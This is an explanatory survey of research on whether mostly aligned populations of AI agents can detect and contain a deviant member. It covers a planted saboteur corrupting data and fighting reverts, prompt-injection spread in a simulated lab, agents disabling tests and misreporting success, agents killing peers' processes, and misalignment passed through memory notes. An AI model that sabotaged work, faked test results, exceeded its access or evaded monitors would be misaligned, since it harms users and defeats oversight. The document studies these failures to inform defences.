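# Can a population of mostly aligned AI agents detect and contain a deviant one?

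## What the question asks and what containment requires

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, files or messages. As of late 2026, companies run agents in teams, sometimes thousands at a time. One hope for keeping these teams safe is that if most of the agents behave as intended, they might notice a member that doesn't and stop it, roughly as people expect colleagues in a hospital or an accounts department to do. Whether AI agents can do this is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "stop" means.

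### How agents work, alone and together

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which a model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to it as new text. An agent fixing a bug might read the complaint, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try something else, continuing for hours without human input. The agent's transcript is the record of its actions and tool outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning.

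A set of agents that share a task, a system or a channel is a population, whether or not anyone meant them to interact. A peer is another agent in the same population with no special authority. Populations vary widely in size. The AI Village, a public experiment, started with four agents that shared a goal, a group chat and email, and each had its own virtual computer. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each worked on its own isolated virtual machine, and they interacted only through a code repository and a database,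 where they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work.

Other populations have no leader. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and asked them to review one another's findings. Some populations are not assembled as a team at all and exist only because different people's tasks overlap. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) points to products that let several people's agents fill one group food order or work in the same office chat channel. An agent that misbehaves there can still harm the other agents' users.

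No person reads everything that a large population of agents writes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the effort that settled a famous question about fluid flow produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) over some 88 hours, with on the order of 10,000 agents working at once in the group that found the answer. The agents sent an average of eight or nine messages a second. If a token averages three quarters of a word, someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read the output.

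So developers have other AI models do most of the reading. An agent appointed to inspect other agents' work or messages is called a monitor. In Martin's team of 1,000, an automated monitor reviewed every action. Investigators also use AI models to review what agents did after an incident. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to review. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost of the AI models that helped with the analysis at roughly $400,000. If people can't watch and monitors may miss things, detection depends on the agents working alongside the deviant.

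### Aligned, deviant, detected, contained

An aligned agent does what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. A deviant agent knowingly or persistently acts against those intentions. The cause may be its training, hostile instructions, or an outsider who has taken control of it. The words "knowingly or persistently" exclude honest mistakes. Here, an agent acts knowingly if its transcript shows it stating a limit and then crossing it, whether or not it is conscious.

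That does happen in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them, and agents that claimed a review agent's approval they did not have. Around 2% of sessions included severe cases of misrepresenting success, and around 2% included severe cases of evading a monitor. The base rate is the share of agents or runs that are deviant before anyone has seen evidence. Zhang's percentages are not quite base rates, since an agent that oversells its results may have lost track of them, but they suggest that deviance is uncommon and that we shouldn't assume a team of a thousand agents has no deviant ones.

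Detection means that at least one other agent or person correctly identifies the deviant behaviour. A detector that flags everyone will flag the deviant, but it doesn't distinguish the deviant from innocent agents. A detector's false alarm rate is the share of innocent agents or runs that it flags, and a high rate can make the detector useless even if it never misses deviant behaviour.

Containment requires more than detection: the deviant has to lose the ability to do further harm, and someone has to stop or reverse the effects of what it has already done. An agent is not contained if an engineer has deleted it but its faulty code still handles customers' payments, or if the team has repaired its damage but it still has its password. How hard containment is depends on what the agent could access, and agents can access more than they used to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*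 (2026) separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. On damage, it reports that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

Researchers have started to measure detection and containment separately. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) planted misaligned players in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which four players run a kitchen together, and divided a team's robustness into detection, correction and calibration. Over 720 episodes, the teams eventually named nearly all of the bad players, but they recovered only when the same message both named the culprit and diagnosed what had gone wrong. A kitchen game is very different from a software company, but the gap between identifying the culprit and restoring the team's work matters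 in both.

### Five steps

For peers to contain a deviant, five things have to go right, in this order:

1. A peer notices that something is off.
2. The peer judges it correctly, as deviance and not a bug or an odd but legitimate instruction, and pins it on the right agent.
3. The peer reports it to a person or an authority, or warns other agents.
4. Someone who gets the message has the power to act, for instance to revoke a password, halt a program or reject a piece of code.
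5. The action holds: the deviant doesn't come back by another route, and its effects don't outlast it.

An invented example shows that four out of five can be of little use. Six agents are building the refund page of an online shop. The agent in charge of testing finds that three of its 40 tests fail, and edits the results file to show 40 passes. (In a real session that Zhang published, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted.) A reviewing agent happens to rerun the tests and gets three failures. It compares the file with the log, sees that after the run the tester's account changed three lines, and repeats the tests to rule out a fluke. It then writes to the engineer on duty, who shuts the tester down and restores the true results.

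Before the shutdown, the tester had left a line in the team's notes saying that refund failures come from a fault in the test machine and should count as passes. The harness started a new tester, which read the notes and followed them. By morning the file showed 40 passes again, and the page went live and paid out the wrong refunds. Containment failed even though the team had noticed, judged, reported and acted correctly.

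The other steps can fail just as easily. If nobody reruns the tests, containment never begins. If the reviewer blames the agent that wrote the refund code, the engineer shuts down an innocent agent and the tester carries on. If the report sits in a queue until Monday, nobody reads it until after the launch. If it goes only to a fellow agent with no rights over the tester's account, two agents know about the problem but neither can act on it.

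Containment requires every step to succeed, so it can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, all five succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 90% per step, the figure is 59%. These rates are hypothetical, but because detection is only part of the process, a study that reports a high detection rate may show little about containment.

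The power to act can also make things worse if an agent misjudges the situation. Anthropic had three copies of the same model work on one program, telling each to rewrite it in a different programming language without telling it about the others. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to find and kill the others' processes. Each copy noticed real interference, mistook it for sabotage, and had the means to respond, though none had set out to do harm. Models differed a lot, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ended in a truce. Still, giving every agent the power to shut down its peers would not obviously make the population safer.

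### What "mostly aligned" covers

The same five steps can be fairly easy or close to hopeless depending on how the deviance came about. Three situations need keeping apart.

The simplest case is a lone deviant among independent peers, where having more peers makes detection more likely. If each peer independently has a one-in-five chance of noticing the deviant, ten peers will all miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The deviant can still be hard to spot, because it need not say anything false. *Who's the Mole?* (2025), a study of agents that hide their intentions, gives the example of a malicious agent that nudges a discussion away from the user's problem and towards a related but irrelevant one, which its cooperative peers then elaborate.

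A deviant agent's misaligned ideas or behaviours may also spread to its peers, either because it persuades them or because they copy it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, calls this agent-agent spread. Agents that cooperate with one another against the intentions of those they work for are colluding, and each agent that joins the deviant becomes an accomplice and is no longer a witness who might have reported it. If that agent is the reviewer, the chain ends at its third step. How readily this happens is unsettled. Anderson cites 2026 work by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the risk easy to mitigate at present, but suspects that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread.

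Finally, a population can drift together without one deviant agent starting it. Anderson describes environment-agent spread, in which a feature of a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository, sets off many agents at once. Agents can also drift together because those running on the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million and the system accepted 117. It's debatable whether any single agent was deviant, but the shared system became useless and there was no sensible majority to object.

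Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents make together because they share a model, training data or information. They make a lone deviant harder to detect than it would be if its peers erred independently. If each peer misses a problem 80% of the time, ten independent peers will all miss it only 11% of the time, but ten peers with exactly the same blind spots will still miss it 80% of the time.

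"Mostly aligned" accurately describes a population with a lone deviant. If the deviant recruits others, the description holds only while the recruits are few. It doesn't hold for a population that has drifted out of alignment together, even if each member passed its safety tests alone and anyone would have called the population mostly aligned the day before. A developer who uses the phrase is therefore predicting how agents will behave together, which tests on single agents can't settle.

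People who are hopeful about peer oversight point out that aligned agents are numerous, work as fast as the deviant one, and see files and messages that no person will open. A deviant agent that lies must also keep its story consistent with every honest agent's report. In Anthropic's tests with an unreliable source, newer models handled contradictions better than older ones.

Sceptics, including Anderson and Bariach (2026) in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, reply that making each model well-behaved does not make the group safe. Agents running on the same model may fail together, or may treat a peer's misconduct as a reason to join in. An agent that objects may have nobody to report to, or nobody who can act on its report.

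## One planted saboteur in a small team of agents

A lone deviant among honest peers is the simplest case and the easiest to stage. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small experiment of this kind with six copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, all running gpt-5.1-codex-mini. The agents shared a workspace on one Linux machine and worked on a real research task. They had to generate three families of random networks (sets of points in which chance decides which pairs are linked), compute standard measurements across a grid of settings, and write a report. The experimenter told them that the results would be part of a published paper.

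Agent A coordinated the team and randomly assigned the other five roles at the start of each run. Three agents were simulation leads, each responsible for one family of networks. An analyst processed the data and wrote the report, and an independent auditor checked everyone's methods and results. The agents communicated through shared files. Each also kept an encrypted diary that the others couldn't read, so the experimenter could compare what an agent told its colleagues with what it wrote in private.

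Agent F was the saboteur but didn't know it. The model refused when the experimenter asked it outright to commit scientific fraud, so the experimenter gave F a private briefing that presented five distortions of the study as "non-negotiable scientific standards". For example, F was to rescale the data incorrectly, remove outliers on one side only, and tone down the report so that a "strong effect" became "modest variation". The briefing also instructed F to enforce these standards even if the coordinator objected, and to be suspicious of the other agents' motives. F counts as deviant because it persistently worked against the purpose of the study, but it was sincere and had no reason to hide what it was doing. The experimenter ran the team six times with the briefing and five times without it, as controls.

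### The same saboteur in three jobs

F followed its briefing in every sabotage run and applied whichever distortions its job allowed. How well the team coped depended heavily on F's job.

As a simulation lead, F corrupted the raw data. In one run, the auditor read F's simulation code before F had produced any output, found an undocumented transformation and reported it to the coordinator. The coordinator ordered a fix and escalated six times, but F kept refusing. The analyst then left F's data out, and the team submitted an incomplete study. This is about the best outcome in the experiment, since the false data never reached the results, but F still blocked a third of the study just by not cooperating. In other runs, the coordinator replaced F's code and reran the simulation itself.

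As the analyst, F corrupted the software that turned data into results and left the raw data unchanged. One step divided every measurement by log(n), where n is normally the number of points in the network. This creates a false trend. A measurement that is the same in networks of 100 and 1,000 points looks a third smaller in the larger one after the division, because log 100 is two thirds of log 1,000. The auditor objected that the division was undocumented, so F documented it. The auditor then checked that the rescaled values were consistent with one another and signed off. According to F's diary, its colleagues had also asked it to keep the original columns, but it continued to publish only the rescaled ones.

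The worst outcome came when F was the auditor, because it had a pretext for changing everyone's work. It edited the other agents' code to put the incorrect rescaling into all the main simulation scripts. Its teammates noticed the problem and reverted the changes, but F reimposed them, modifying the code at least six times. The data on disk at the end of the run was F's corrupted version.

### A contest of automatic reverts

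In one run with F as a simulation lead, the agents automated this struggle. The coordinator wrote a script that detected F's outputs and reverted them. F wrote a counter-script that "corrected" the other agents' outputs. The coordinator then built a program that overwrote F's simulation script from a template whenever the two diverged, and F tried to modify that program. The auditor set up a log that timestamped each change, and noted that F could flip the data back "at any moment", so the summaries that depended on the data had to stay blocked.

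Nobody had asked any agent to write enforcement software. The contest resembles an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one model fought each other because they had conflicting orders. Many of those conflicts ended once the agents recognised that the others had different instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised to one another, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. F had been briefed to distrust the others and not to stop because of their objections, which made such a truce less likely.

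Better scripts might not have resolved the conflict, because the result depends on who writes last as long as both sides can edit the same files. The coordinator needed a power that F lacked, such as the ability to remove F's write access. The experimenter suggests testing coordinators that can reassign an uncooperative agent's role. The auditor's response was probably more useful. Its log didn't stop anything, but it left evidence that someone with more authority could have used, and the block kept doubtful data out of the summaries in the meantime.

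### Checking the work and checking the paperwork

The teams caught corrupted raw data more readily than corrupted analysis because they could compare the raw data with something F didn't control. Theory predicts many properties of random networks. For instance, if each pair among n points has a link with probability p, the network should have about p × n(n − 1)/2 links. A peer could also run its own calculation. Derived results are harder to check because a peer has to start again from the original measurements, which F declined to publish when it was the analyst.

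Anthropic tested the value of independent information more directly. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and its only information about the world came from four scripted scouts. The scouts' reports overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Overlap between sources therefore helps only if the agent uses it. Without overlap, as when only one agent runs the analysis, even a very capable peer has no contradiction to find.

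The auditors in the Codex experiment were often able to check the work but checked the wrong things. They confirmed that agents had documented their transformations, that row counts matched and that random seeds followed the prescribed formula. They less often asked whether a transformation made scientific sense or changed the study's conclusions, so documentation was an effective reply to the auditor's objection. The teams accepted F's distortions more readily when F openly defended them as method than when it produced corrupted output without explanation. The experimenter thinks the auditors probably worked this way because of their instructions. If so, a different instruction might have helped a lot, because an auditor that reran the analysis without dividing by log(n) would have seen the trend disappear.

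*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared three team structures and found that a hierarchy, with one agent above two that talked to each other, lost 5.5% of its performance to faulty members, while the other two structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Allowing agents to challenge one another's output, and adding an inspector to review and correct messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. But the faults were mistakes inserted into agents' responses, which is a milder problem than an agent that argues for its mistakes and restores them after they are corrected. The runs with F as auditor also show the weakness of relying on an inspector, since the most trusted checker can do the most damage if it is the deviant.

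All this rests on eleven tests with one model on one task, and the experimenter says the findings need replication. The six sabotage runs covered three kinds of job, an average of two runs per job. An outcome that happens only 22% of the time would turn up in both of two runs about once in twenty tries, so the runs can illustrate differences between jobs but can't support rates. The write-up gives no false alarm rate for the five control runs, so it's unclear how readily the same teams would have quarantined an honest colleague with an unusual method. The mechanism is still plausible because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to networks. Peers can catch an error only if they can compare the work with something the deviant didn't produce.

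### Instructions that pass from peer to peer

F sometimes got its work accepted, but its teammates did not take up its aims. A compromised agent can do more if it gets others to act for it. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated automated chemistry laboratory with seven agents: a project manager called Atlas, a robot technician called Deng and five specialists. Atlas received the ordinary task of improving the crystals of a porous material and began to assign the work. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a randomly chosen specialist a malicious instruction intended to make the laboratory's robot set off an explosion. They excluded Atlas because its messages carried authority, and Deng because it would probably have carried out the order without passing it on.

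The instruction spread through the team. The agents mostly reworded it for their colleagues, so a filter that looked for the original wording would have missed many of the new versions. With no defence, the laboratory survived 76.7% of runs on average across five OpenAI models and exploded in the rest.

The researchers then tried four defences, none of which mentioned explosions, and applied each to every agent in the team. Two were written instructions. The passive version told agents to watch for suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to alert their fellow agents. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of handling a bad request safely. In one such memory, an agent receives an urgent order to ship the laboratory's microscopes to an unfamiliar address. In a passive vaccine the agent ignores the bad request, and in an active one it also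 contacts its colleagues.

To find out what the defences cost, Peigné and colleagues separately gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
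| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents suspicious of almost anything unusual. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both kinds of instruction prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests that agents accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instructions and to 16.7% with the active ones. Such a team would be hard to hijack but would also struggle with any job that needed an unusual step. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation on average, so the trade-off in the paper's title exists for instructions but may be avoidable with vaccines.

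The evidence that it helps for agents to warn one another, as well as refuse the bad request themselves, is weaker than the 90% suggests. Active and passive instructions did about equally well on average, at 87.8% and 87.2%. The active vaccine beat the passive one by 6.7 points, which is borderline given the margins of error, and the results differed by model. Teams running GPT-4o mini survived 50% of runs with the passive vaccine and 86.1% with the active one, but for GPT-3.5 the active vaccine was worse, at 80.6% against 94.4%. GPT-3.5 also did worse with active instructions than with no defence.

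A run also counted as a success if the agents stopped sending messages or reached the message limit before anything exploded. A team could therefore be rated "robust" because the plot failed, even if nobody correctly identified the compromised agent. The models are old and the researchers used only simple attacks, so I expect the exact percentages to be out of date. But general suspicion has drawbacks for any team that has to decide how much to trust its members.

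### Warnings and rumours in a live deployment

Those agents warned each other because somebody had told them to or had given them a memory of doing it, but agents can also do so spontaneously. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own machines, email accounts and access to the chat platform Discord. One researcher separately asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later their owner reminded both to deal with their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was approaching them both in the same way, starting with a conversation about research and working up to requests that revealed how their systems were organised. Mira thanked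 Doug and said it would stop complying with such requests.

In this small case, one agent did correct another. It worked because Doug had received the same request and could see what Mira had done with it. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so a later session might well have complied again. The misbehaving party was also a person outside the team, and Mira was a peer that had been too trusting. An agent that was trying to give away information might not have accepted Doug's advice.

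The same two agents showed how peers can reassure each other too easily. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their real owner and to have lost the owner's Discord and email accounts to an impostor. Neither agent believed it, and Mira praised the "good redundancy" of having reached the same verdict. They then checked by asking the Discord account whether its user was still their owner. If the story had been true, the impostor would have answered. The agents were right about the email, but the second opinion added little because both relied on the same account. Elsewhere in the study, an agent refused to publish a disguised message designed to make other agents leak information and post false claims. It also refused to follow similar instructions that the researcher put in an image.

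Another agent, Ash, did help spread harm. A researcher persuaded it to follow a shared "constitution" that the researcher could keep editing, and later added instructions to act against other agents and people. Ash refused about half the time at first, but complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It sent manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, to get it to shut down, and removed people from the Discord server. It also shared the constitution with other agents without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible route to them. Separately, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency in which a named person was threatening others. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and to others, and within minutes members of the laboratory were asking about it.

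Doug's warning and Ash's false alarm spread in much the same way. Channels that let agents share suspicions quickly can also spread false accusations, so an agent that receives an accusation needs some way to check whether it is true. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. They also gave the agents more access, and let more people talk to them, than the underlying software's developers recommend.

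### How readily aligned peers pick up misbehaviour

Ash acted on an attacker's instructions, but several 2026 studies look at whether agents behave worse simply from dealing with peers that misbehave. Li and Acquisti (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending businesses over simulated years. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, though no one had prompted the agents to misbehave. An agent that received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending a misaligned reply, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. This effect is modest, and part of it may be retaliation between competitors with separate owners, which would be less common within a team. Running low on stock had a similar effect, multiplying the odds by 1.58.

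Models also differ in how they respond to a deviant agent. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play repeated games in which each could cooperate or exploit the others, and gave them a personality questionnaire before and after. When all three players had neutral instructions, Llama 3.3's score for Machiavellianism rose by 6 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. When one of the other players had instructions to win by any means, it rose by 36 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's score also rose, but gpt-oss-120b's hardly changed and Qwen2.5's fell. Repeating the model's original instructions during the game often made the problem worse, whereas reminding it of traits it had shown beforehand generally helped. These results are questionnaire answers, and an agent that agrees with a cynical statement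 after a game won't necessarily sabotage another agent's code.

A stubborn minority can also shift the decisions of honest peers. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 agents, all running the small model Llama-3.1-8B, decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The agents met in pairs and remembered their last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with attackers that always chose to dismiss.

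The pressure on the honest agents is easy to calculate. If k of N agents are attackers and the honest ones dismiss with probability m, the share of dismissals that an agent sees is roughly

((N − k) × m + k) / N.

With three attackers among 12 agents, and honest agents that dismiss 40% of the time, the overall dismissal rate is 55%. Honest agents that see this dismiss more themselves, which influences their peers, until the rate settles. Magistrali and Shani measured how agents reacted to their peers before any attack and used this to predict where the rate would settle. For two, four and five attackers, they predicted 60%, 65% and 68%, and observed 61%, 66% and 68%. At least in this setting, developers could therefore estimate how vulnerable a population is before an attack occurs.

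They also tried letting agents see one another's reasons. In one borderline case, where three attackers argued for dismissal, the honest agents' chance of dismissing rose by 21 percentage points when they couldn't see honest peers' reasons and fell by 2 points when they could. Visible reasons seemed to be a strong defence in that case, but in a related one they made agents dismiss more even without attackers, and the population reached the threshold for a takeover sooner. A clear rule seems a better safeguard. When the policy forbade using a missing record as grounds for dismissal, dismissals stayed low even with six attackers, though the attackers' arguments still raised them somewhat.

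Two things limit what can be concluded from these numbers. The instructions rewarded agents for matching their partners, which built in pressure to conform. The result also may not carry over to other models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that groups could end up supporting an opinion they would normally reject if enough members started out with it, but this depended on both the model and the question.

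Magistrali and Shani's most encouraging result is that the average rate of dismissal returned close to its original level when they replaced six attackers with new honest agents, after either five or thirty rounds. Recovery was less stable when they removed the attackers without replacing them and left six survivors with their memories. In all four of those runs, the survivors left the takeover state but later returned to it, at least for a time.

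The agents in that experiment remembered only their last five encounters. Many working agents keep notes for much longer, and an agent may also take over a task that another has already corrupted. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how Claude models behave when their task history already contains the start of a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four began sabotage unprompted. These rates are low, but the models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. An agent that declines to continue the sabotage also may not have reported it.

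Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates when they studied long-term memory. They gave one agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it couldn't carry out, let it write notes, and then started an aligned agent with those notes and an unrelated task. Across ten models, the aligned successor carried out the goal in 58% of runs. The figure was 18% when the first agent's instructions described its values without stating the goal. In one scenario, an agent at a bank's fraud desk had good evidence that a customer was innocent. Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the customer's account in none of eight runs without a misaligned predecessor, but in seven of eight when it was given such a predecessor's notes.

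The gap between 58% and the single-digit rates at UK AISI has several likely causes. Das and colleagues searched for prompts that produced the behaviour and measured the best ones, so their figure shows what can happen under favourable conditions, not how often it happens in ordinary teams. The goals also differed. Clearly harmful ones spread in 48% of runs and less blatant ones in 68%, presumably because agents more easily mistake less blatant goals for ordinary policy. An AI auditor that read each note before storage cut the rate to 14% for clearly harmful goals but only to 40% for less blatant ones. It saw only the text of the note, much like an auditor that confirms that F has documented its method without checking whether the method is right.

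Spread between different models matters particularly because a capable, well-behaved agent may inherit notes from a weaker one. In a scenario where the goal was to destroy a colleague's branch of code, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two of eight runs when another copy of Sol had written the notes, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had. Sol readily followed such notes but was less likely to write them, so testing it on its own would have missed much of the danger.

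Later agents sometimes caught the problem. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the misaligned agent and the successor they tested. In one series, the agent in the eleventh session recognised that an inherited instruction to copy a model to an outside computer was malicious, and added a warning for its successors. The goal did not persist beyond that session. In another series, the first agent to inherit an instruction checked it against the actual system and flagged it as inconsistent or planted. Both series involved some of the most harmful goals in the study. In five of the eight series in which memory grew substantially, the rate of misbehaviour stayed close to its full level through all 100 sessions.

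## Majority voting among agents and the problem of shared errors

In many of the experiments with planted saboteurs, the outcome depended on whether one well-placed peer judged the situation correctly. Letting the whole population vote is an obvious improvement, since a lone deviant has only one vote. One old theorem addresses whether the honest members can agree at all when others lie, and another addresses whether the majority will be right.

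### Agreement when some members lie

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, although some of them are traitors. The generals represent the parts of a computer system. A Byzantine agent, a term derived from this paper, is one that may do anything, including telling different peers different things.

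The problem reduces to one agent sending a value to the others. All honest recipients must use the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one the sender sent. If a group can do this, each member can send its opinion in turn, so that all honest members hold the same list of opinions and count the same majority.

Three agents can't always agree on what to do if one of them lies. Say A has to tell B and C whether to ship or hold a piece of code. Suppose A is honest and tells both to ship, but C falsely tells B that A said "hold". B must ship, because A is honest. Now suppose A is the liar, and tells B to ship and C to hold. C truthfully tells B that A said "hold". B has received the same messages as before, so it ships again. By the same argument, C must follow what A told it, so C holds, and the two honest agents act differently. Better rules wouldn't help, because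 B can't tell the two situations apart.

Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D, each of them tells the other two what it received, and each adopts the majority value among its three. If A is honest and D lies, B has two true copies and one false one. If A lies, B, C and D still exchange their values honestly, so they all hold the same three values and reach the same answer.

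The limit for larger groups follows from the three-agent case. If some method let nine agents tolerate three liars, three agents could each simulate three of the nine and use the method to tolerate one liar, which is impossible. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars.

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three liars but not four, even though six honest agents would still be a majority. With three liars among ten agents, the original method takes four rounds and 9 + 9×8 + 9×8×7 + 9×8×7×6 = 3,609 messages to pass on one value, so all ten agents need about 36,000 messages to share their opinions.

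Signatures make this much easier. If nobody can forge or alter another agent's signed message, B and C can show each other the orders that A signed. Two contradictory orders prove that A lied, and B and C can both use the same default order instead. Three agents can then tolerate one liar, and Lamport and colleagues give a method that handles any number of liars. A shared log that nobody can edit afterwards gives similar protection if all agents post to it, because A can't tell B one thing and C another.

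The theorem guarantees only that the honest agents agree, and they may agree on something false. If a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, the method ensures only that every processor uses that same reading. Similarly, if seven honest agents out of ten misread a test log in the same way, they will agree on the wrong result. The theorem doesn't remove the liar either. Signatures expose an agent that contradicts itself, but the protocol can't detect a saboteur that tells everyone the same lie, so the saboteur keeps its password.

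Lamport and colleagues accepted that a few traitors could swing a close vote, because when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, neither plan can be called bad. That reasoning works for a battle plan, but it works less well when agents vote on whether another agent has falsified its results, because one of the two answers is wrong.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in its own voting protocol. Ten agents judged whether the evidence supported a claim. The eight honest agents split five to three for "insufficient", and two liars voted "support", which tied the vote. The protocol's published tie-break rule favoured "support", so it issued a valid certificate for the verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Two liars in ten is well within the Byzantine limit. A four-line fix that required a margin of at least one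 vote closed the loophole with almost no drawback.

### Eleven reviewers and one blind spot

The hope that a majority will be right comes from the jury theorem Condorcet published in 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, the original theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, and vote independently. Under those conditions, adding voters makes the majority more reliable.

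Suppose that eleven reviewers each judge correctly 80% of the time whether an agent has sabotaged a piece of work. The chance that at least six of them are right is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹¹⁻ᵏ,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of eleven. The total is 98.8%, so the vote cuts the error rate from one in five to about one in 85.

Now suppose that all the reviewers are wrong about the same one case in ten. Each can still be right 80% of the time overall by being right in 89% of the other cases, but the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many reviewers there are. Three fully independent reviewers, each 80% accurate, would reach 89.6% by majority vote, so in this example eleven reviewers with a shared blind spot are about as accurate as three independent ones.

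Liars also quickly reduce the majority's accuracy. If one of the eleven reviewers always votes for the wrong answer and the other ten are independent, the majority is right 96.7% of the time. With two liars the figure is 91.4%, and with three it is 79.7%. Three liars among eleven is still within the Byzantine limit, so the honest reviewers could be sure of agreeing on the result of the vote, but that result would be slightly less accurate than a single honest reviewer's answer.

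### How alike the mistakes are

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same developer agreed on errors somewhat more often. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

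To see what this does to a vote, researchers borrow a formula from survey statistics. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation this is n, and with perfect correlation it is 1. However many judges there are, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong in 51 of 1,000 cases, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched that of most of 100 human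 annotators, and people often disagree on these questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, picking the better of two responses.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges on pairs of responses, one of which was known to be better. Some judges were frontier models, the most capable available, and others were small models that anyone can download.

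| Panel | Average judge right | Majority right | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven developers (Kohli) | 68% | 72.0% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 66% | 70.5% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
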